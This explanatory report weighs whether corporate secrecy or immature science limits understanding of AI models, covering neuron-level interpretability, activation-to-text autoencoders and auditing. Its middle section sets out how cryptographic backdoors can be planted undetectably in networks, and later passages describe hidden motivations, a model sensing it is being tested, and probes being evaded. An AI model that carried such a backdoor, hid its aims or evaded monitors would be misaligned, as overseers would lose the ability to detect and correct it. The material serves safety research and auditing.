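Some things about their models are unknown to developers only because they haven't checked. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. The company wrote that if its current system for monitoring chains of thought had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry also searched METR's report on the incident for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. As far as the published accounts show, nobody examined the main model's internals during the attack, and afterwards even OpenAI's researchers could not query it. Henry concludes that the model "looked unreadable because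 it went unread", but concedes that tools for reading such long episodes are still at an early stage.

### What researchers have learned from open models

Anyone can inspect open-weight models, so they offer a test of how much secrecy matters. If secrecy were the main obstacle to understanding models, researchers should by now understand Llama, Qwen and OLMo well.

Researchers understand parts of these models. They had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons, the small units that each compute one number and pass it on, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead they trained separate programs, such as sparse autoencoders, to break a model's activity into simpler pieces. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as those programs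 do, meaning that only a few neurons are needed at a time.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of these outputs had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

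Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that responds to unrelated prompts but makes the same contribution to each. It promotes the word "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when one is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

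Knowing what individual neurons do isn't enough to predict what a model will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model each time it ran. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. So the model needs only a small share of its neurons to predict any given piece of text almost as well. But loss averaged over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, switching off the neurons responsible would barely change its average loss.

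Larger models may also take longer to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, including OLMo, needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

Researchers have found hidden behaviour in open models mainly when someone had put it there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. They also examined public models that had undergone unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, as Che and colleagues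 had found by fine-tuning.

Researchers have no list of the actual faults in a model as its developer released it, so they cannot fully check an audit's results. If they search K3 for a hidden aim and find none, they cannot tell whether the model has no such aim or their method missed it. Experiments with planted faults give some idea of how often a method misses faults, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

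### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that in some cases even complete access to a model's weights would not be enough to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate on the bank's test cases. But for a fee, the company can secretly change a few digits of the amount an applicant requests so that the program approves the loan. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor.

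One method relies on digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The dishonest company adds a component that treats some digits of each application as a signature on the rest. The component overrides the program's normal decision only if the signature is valid.

Testing has almost no chance of triggering this backdoor. Suppose that one string of digits in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature for a given application. An auditor who tried a billion random strings a second would take about 10²² years, on average, to find one. The proof covers clever searches as well as random ones, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on these functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

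An auditor with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, because the construction does not try to hide it. She would then know the program had a backdoor, but she could not find an input that triggered it. Fine-tuning might not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network, at a similar size, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged, although a model that never responded to fine-tuning would look suspicious.

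The other backdoor is invisible even to someone who has the weights. It works in a simple kind of network that multiplies its input by random numbers, takes cosines, and adds up the results using trained weights:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that training never changes, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. A positive sum means approval. An honest developer draws each gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one chooses a secret list of numbers, s, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any application then moves every cosine by half a turn, ignoring full turns, which reverses its sign:

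cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Since every term changes sign, the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to find the pattern in the random numbers without knowing s. No efficient algorithm can do this, even with all the weights and training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar backdoor for another simple network depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables.

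| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Auditor who can only send queries | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Auditor who has the weights | May see the mechanism but cannot trigger it | Cannot distinguish the network from an honest one |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems, or sparse PCA, are hard |
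| Weakness | The mechanism is not disguised | Anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out s |

The random-number backdoor was designed for a much simpler network than a frontier language model, which has many layers, all of which the developer trains. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. It also requires a dishonest developer, whereas safety researchers worry more about aims that arise in training without anyone intending them. The proof gives no reason to think that accidental aims would be as well hidden. But it does show that, under its assumptions, no practical method of inspecting weights can guarantee that an arbitrary network has no backdoor.

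Full disclosure would not solve this problem. The proof still holds if the developer publishes the random numbers, or proves that it ran the right training program on the right data. An auditor would have to supply the random numbers herself, or generate them jointly with the developer. She would need to be involved before training began, which is a reason to bring in evaluators earlier than most arrangements do now.

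### What developers can read in their own models

A developer has all the access an auditor could need, so its own research shows how much anyone can currently learn from that access. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original main goal of fully explaining how neural networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

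Urgency also prompted the change. Lindsey expects auditors to learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic has had more success translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. The reconstructions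 captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept returning to the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language.

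The tool's descriptions also contain made-up details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in it. When the tool indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, nobody can check this directly, because the model's beliefs can't be observed. The team could only check whether the signal rose and fell as expected. According to Noqta, the signal appeared in 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This is evidence that the tool measures something real.

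Noqta reports that even with the tool, AI auditors identified a model's hidden motivation in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% with other methods. The model came from the auditing game that three of four human teams had won. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A model might also learn to evade such monitors. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe eventually detected none of the behaviour it was built to catch, though the researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer therefore has a reason to keep the details of its monitors confidential, at least from anyone who might train a model to evade them.

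### Whether secrecy is the lesser problem

One view is that secrecy matters less than it seems, because the material companies withhold would mostly show that they are uncertain too. Anthropic's team has its models' weights, data and training records but still cannot fully explain the models. METR read material withheld from the public and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Cotra observes that developers publish results on alignment tests, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The developers may not be able to tell either. On this view, money and talent should go first to the science of understanding and testing models, because publishing every internal report would leave most of these questions unanswered.

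The opposing view is that secrecy slows the science. Most of the neuron research used open models, even when the researchers had ties to Anthropic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks some of this research will probably carry over to frontier companies' models, but points out that outsiders cannot check while their design is secret. Outsiders also could not have traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data or compared test prompts with real conversations.

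Open weights only partly make up for this. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Henry notes that studying such a large model takes a lot of computing power. The companies that can afford this work may also hire the outside experts. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. An acquisition could give Goodfire's researchers better access to frontier models, but they would no longer be outsiders.

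Secrecy also hides what developers have already seen. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". When a company doesn't report a failure it has seen, the failure stays unknown to everyone else. If each company sees a few examples of a new kind of misbehaviour and keeps them private, nobody has enough examples to study it properly.

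The two views are compatible, and some people hold both. In a November lecture in Toronto, which Henry describes, Paul Christiano said that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months was "closely held proprietary information". He also said that as systems become superhuman, "we can no longer understand how these systems think". Disclosure would help with the forecast, because the companies have the relevant measurements, but understanding how the systems think requires methods that nobody has yet.

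### Evidence that would favour each view

Researchers could find out which problem is holding them back more. The table lists four comparisons.

| Comparison | Secrecy is secondary if | Secrecy makes the problem worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' conclusions before and after reading withheld evidence | They seldom change | They often change |
| Companies' understanding of their own models and outsiders' understanding of open ones | Both are about equally poor | The companies are well ahead |
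| Assessments with and without training records | The records rarely explain a fault | The records often reveal its cause |
| Methods developed on open models and then tried on closed ones | They work about as well | They fail for reasons that only insiders can see |

METR twice compared Anthropic's private and public reports, and the results are some evidence that withholding information matters. Training records also explained the Russian replies, but researchers tend to publish the cases they solve, so this one may not be typical. The other two comparisons are harder to make, because outsiders do not know how much companies have learned about their own models without publishing it. OpenAI's pilot could help, since it lets Goodfire study the internals of closed models.

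A developer could run a more direct test by giving outside researchers everything it has on a retired model. GPT-3, which OpenAI switched off in 2024, would be a good candidate because much more capable models are already free to download. If hundreds of researchers had its weights, data and training records for a year and could explain little more about it than they can about Llama, that would suggest that secrecy is a secondary problem. If they traced many of its faults to particular data or training decisions, the case for opening newer models to more researchers would be much stronger.
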